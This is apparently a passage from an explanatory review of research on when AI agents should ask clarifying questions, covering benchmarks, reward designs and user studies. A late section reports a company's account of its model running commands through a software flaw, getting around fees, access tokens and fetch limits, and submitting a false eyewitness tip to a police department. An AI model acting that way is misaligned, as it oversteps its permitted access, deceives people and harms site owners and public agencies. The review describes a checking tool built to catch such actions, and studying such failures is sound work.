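In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues had three junior researchers use such an agent for two weeks to find out what people leave out of their questions. The researchers reworded any question that didn't get a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first. Of these 176 first attempts, 45 percent lacked a limit such as a period or population, 37 percent a precise term and 33 percent a preference about the answer.

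Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave three agents the complete and incomplete versions and scored both answers against the complete question. On one benchmark, removing all three kinds of information lowered the average score of Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch from 0.84 to 0.33. DR Tulu, a smaller research agent, fell from 0.79 to 0.29, and GPT-5.4 with search tools fell from 0.61 to 0.22. The cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often as they did for the complete questions, so a user who checked the citations would not find out that the report had answered a different question.

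The next table shows how the agents responded when all three kinds of information were missing. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

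When only one kind of information was missing, no agent asked for clarification in more than 9.5 percent of runs. But the agents had little reason to ask in this set-up, since their instructions didn't mention that a question might be incomplete, and an agent that asked produced no report.

Some of the incomplete questions also make sense as they stand. One original question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the operation was left out, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But a doctor could reasonably ask the general question, and the agent could not tell from the wording that this doctor had a tonsil operation in mind. An agent that misses the omission is more clearly at fault when the question itself shows that something is missing, as in another example where the name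 of a fungus that traps worms was replaced with "a fungus" and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

In three of the four comparisons, answer quality fell more when agents stated an assumption than when they noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents mainly notice the more serious gaps, which are also harder to fill by guessing. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it.

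A clarifying question is hard to answer when the user doesn't know the term it asks for. Someone who writes "a fungus" because they don't know the species can't answer "Which species?" The agent would do better to describe two or three candidates and ask which one sounds right.

### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, argue that language models are poor at asking for clarification because developers train them mainly to answer questions. The team trained a small model to monitor another agent and ask a question when needed.

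During training, the program knows the user's true goal, written out in words, but the model asking the questions doesn't. The reward depends on how much an exchange with the user raises the probability that the model gives to this text:

reward = (1/L) · [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

L is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the goal. Dividing by L keeps long goals from counting more than short ones. Suppose the model gives each token a probability of 0.40 before the exchange and 0.50 after it. The reward is then log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22. If a pointless exchange lowers the probability to 0.36, the reward is log(0.36/0.40) = −0.11. The reward for asking nothing is zero, so the model learns not to ask when it has no useful question.

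A simulated user answers the model's questions. Deng and colleagues designed this user to reveal a detail only when asked a specific, relevant question. If it revealed details more freely, the model could earn a high reward by asking something vague.

In tests with five agents on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, the trained model asked an average of 1.2 questions per task and raised the agents' average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate to 23.0 percent. The trained model helped more with the airline tasks, although it was trained only on shop tasks. But there were just 50 airline tasks, so the difference may not be reliable.

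The weakest of the Qwen agents completed 15.4 percent of the tasks with vague instructions, 17.8 percent with the trained model's questions, and 18 percent with full instructions from the start. The questions therefore recovered nearly everything the agent lost through vague instructions, but it still failed more than 80 percent of the tasks even with full instructions.

When Deng and colleagues let the agent ask more questions, its success rate first rose and then levelled off or fell. They think long exchanges distract the agent.

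### Fewer questions, but longer ones

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant for users who will answer only a limited number of questions. They split each detailed description of a photograph into separate details and hid 1 to 15 of them. The assistant received a short request based on the remaining details and could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

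Training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent when it could ask one question for each detail. Without questions, the trained and untrained assistants both recovered about 14 percent, so training had improved the assistant's questions, not its guessing.

The trained assistant was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it asked too few and recovered fewer details. Training with simulated users who might lose patience at any moment didn't help. With such users, an assistant trained this way recovered 65.9 percent of the details, compared with 69.1 percent for one trained with patient users.

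Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture and answered questions until they wanted to stop.

| Average per picture | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the exchange | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

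People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, and the resulting pictures were closer to the photographs. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people had to read and write more in total, so counting questions understates their effort. The similarity scores compare numerical summaries of the images and don't show whether people liked their pictures better.

The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they knew exactly what they wanted, whereas many real users start with only a rough idea. Users may also never mention a style because they think the assistant can't draw it, and this experiment could not produce that kind of omission.

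### Knowing when to ask

A good question is still a nuisance if the request was already clear. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, therefore train a model with separate rewards for the usefulness of a question and for the decision to ask it. The first resembles Deng and colleagues' reward, but a fixed copy of the model calculates it, so the standard doesn't shift as the model learns. The second depends on whether the request really was ambiguous:

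| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous request** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear request** | −0.3 | 0 |

One test uses questions about financial tables. For example, a user asks for an amount without saying which year, and the table lists both 2018 and 2019. The trained model asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26.0 percent of the clear ones.

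Even with those figures, the model would often ask for clarification unnecessarily, because most questions in this data set are clear. If 16 percent are ambiguous, as Li and colleagues report, 1,000 questions include 160 ambiguous and 840 clear ones. The model would ask for clarification on 140 of the ambiguous questions and 218 of the clear ones, so about 61 percent of its requests would be unnecessary. An assistant that questions roughly a quarter of clear requests could annoy its users.

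In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tries to use instructions alone to get a model to recognise incomplete requests. Developers often ask a model for a single confidence score. If a user wants "a shirt", that score might be low because hundreds of shirts look suitable, or because the user hasn't given a size. More searching could help the model choose among suitable shirts, but only the user can supply the missing size.

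At every step, Matsnev's agent gives one number for its confidence that the next action will help and another for its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty ranges from 0 if the request is complete to 1 if critical details are missing. If it is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask the user for clarification.

Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the tasks. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked with the share of its questions that concerned incomplete tasks. On the household tasks, the average F1 score reached 0.68, which was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence score.

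An agent that always asks would do almost as well, though. It would catch every incomplete task and be right half the time, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1) = 0.67. On the shopping tasks, the new method averaged only 0.455. It classified 68 percent of household tasks and 49 percent of shopping tasks correctly, while a coin toss would get 50 percent. One model, GLM-4.7, did reach 72 percent on the shopping tasks. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is sensible, but most of these models couldn't estimate the second kind well just from being instructed to.

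Across all the tests, the extra instructions also slightly reduced average task success, from 28.6 percent with the simplest method to 27.0 percent with the new one. Matsnev found that in runs that failed only with the new method, agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

### Limits that nobody wrote into the task

An agent can also do harm when it has understood what the user wants but not what it must leave alone. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by the company's model Claude:

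- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it reported in July and September.

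According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send a local police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty. A language model can't have seen anyone in the area, so the statement was false.

Hardly anyone would think to tell an agent not to invent a witness statement, because it seems too obvious to say, like not drenching the neighbour below the balcony. But in the cases involving the fee and the access token, the restriction was already there for the agent to find. The agent only had to treat the obstacle as a reason to stop or ask, without guessing at an unstated wish.

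These cases also involve people other than the user. Most of the planning methods define success by what the user wants, and a user might be happy for an agent to get around a website's fee even though the site's owner would not be. An agent that asked the user about everything and followed every answer could still break other people's rules.

She and her colleagues propose a program, ProvenanceGuard, that checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. It checks whether the tool suits the task, whether every value the agent enters comes from the request or from earlier results, and whether the action follows from the only reasonable reading of the request. Paying the overdue requests fails the third check. The police tip should fail the second, because the agent had no evidence of a sighting.

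Tests with 11 models compared ProvenanceGuard with simply asking a language model whether an action was acceptable. The error rate for bad actions fell from 44.3 to 2.1 percent on a set of safety tasks, but only from 32.4 to 18.7 percent on office tasks. ProvenanceGuard still intervened in 13 percent of the office tasks that the agent had completed successfully, compared with 31 percent for the simpler check. It also can't tell whether an action breaks a third party's rules unless those rules appear in the agent's context.

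Limiting the agent's tools gives more reliable protection but also rules out useful actions. IANS reports that Anthropic has restricted some types of internet access during testing.

### What carries over from planning

The cost-benefit rule for questions applies to language-model agents almost unchanged, and so does the preference for specific questions over open ones. The rule for when to stop asking is harder to transfer. The robot that was asked for tea stopped once it had a plan that would satisfy the user whatever they said next. A language-model agent can't run that test because it usually has no complete list of possible wishes and no exact model of its actions. It has to learn when to stop, which Pranav M R and colleagues' assistant did badly. Without that list and model, an agent also can't easily work out which wishes are out of reach and ask about those first, as the tourist's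 agent did.

Goal alignment's guarantee doesn't apply to language models either, because no amount of training on simulated users can ensure that they find a satisfactory plan whenever one exists.

Language models have the advantage of broad knowledge about what people usually want. A planner will turn on mono audio only if somebody has included that option in its model of the task. The agent in the shared-earphones example turned it on because it used the knowledge that two people splitting a stereo pair each hear only one channel. This knowledge helps most with omissions that most people would make, and less when one user has an unusual belief.

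The largest difference concerns what the user believes about the agent. Li and colleagues say their model responds to the conversation so far instead of keeping an explicit estimate of what the user intends. Deng and colleagues calculate a probability for the user's goal during training, but not for what the user believes about the agent. In the tests with photographs and shopping requests, a program removed details without regard to what anyone believed, so an agent could do well without learning why people leave things out.

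The reason a user leaves something out affects what an agent should do next. Suppose someone asks an agent to email a file to a client and doesn't mention removing the comments. They may want the client to see the comments, in which case the agent should send the file as it is. Or they may think the agent removes comments automatically, in which case it should remove them before sending. An agent that guesses based on what most users want would treat both people the same way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant writes down several guesses about what a user wants before deciding whether to ask. An agent could also write down guesses about what the user thinks will happen, and ask, "Did you expect me to remove the comments?"
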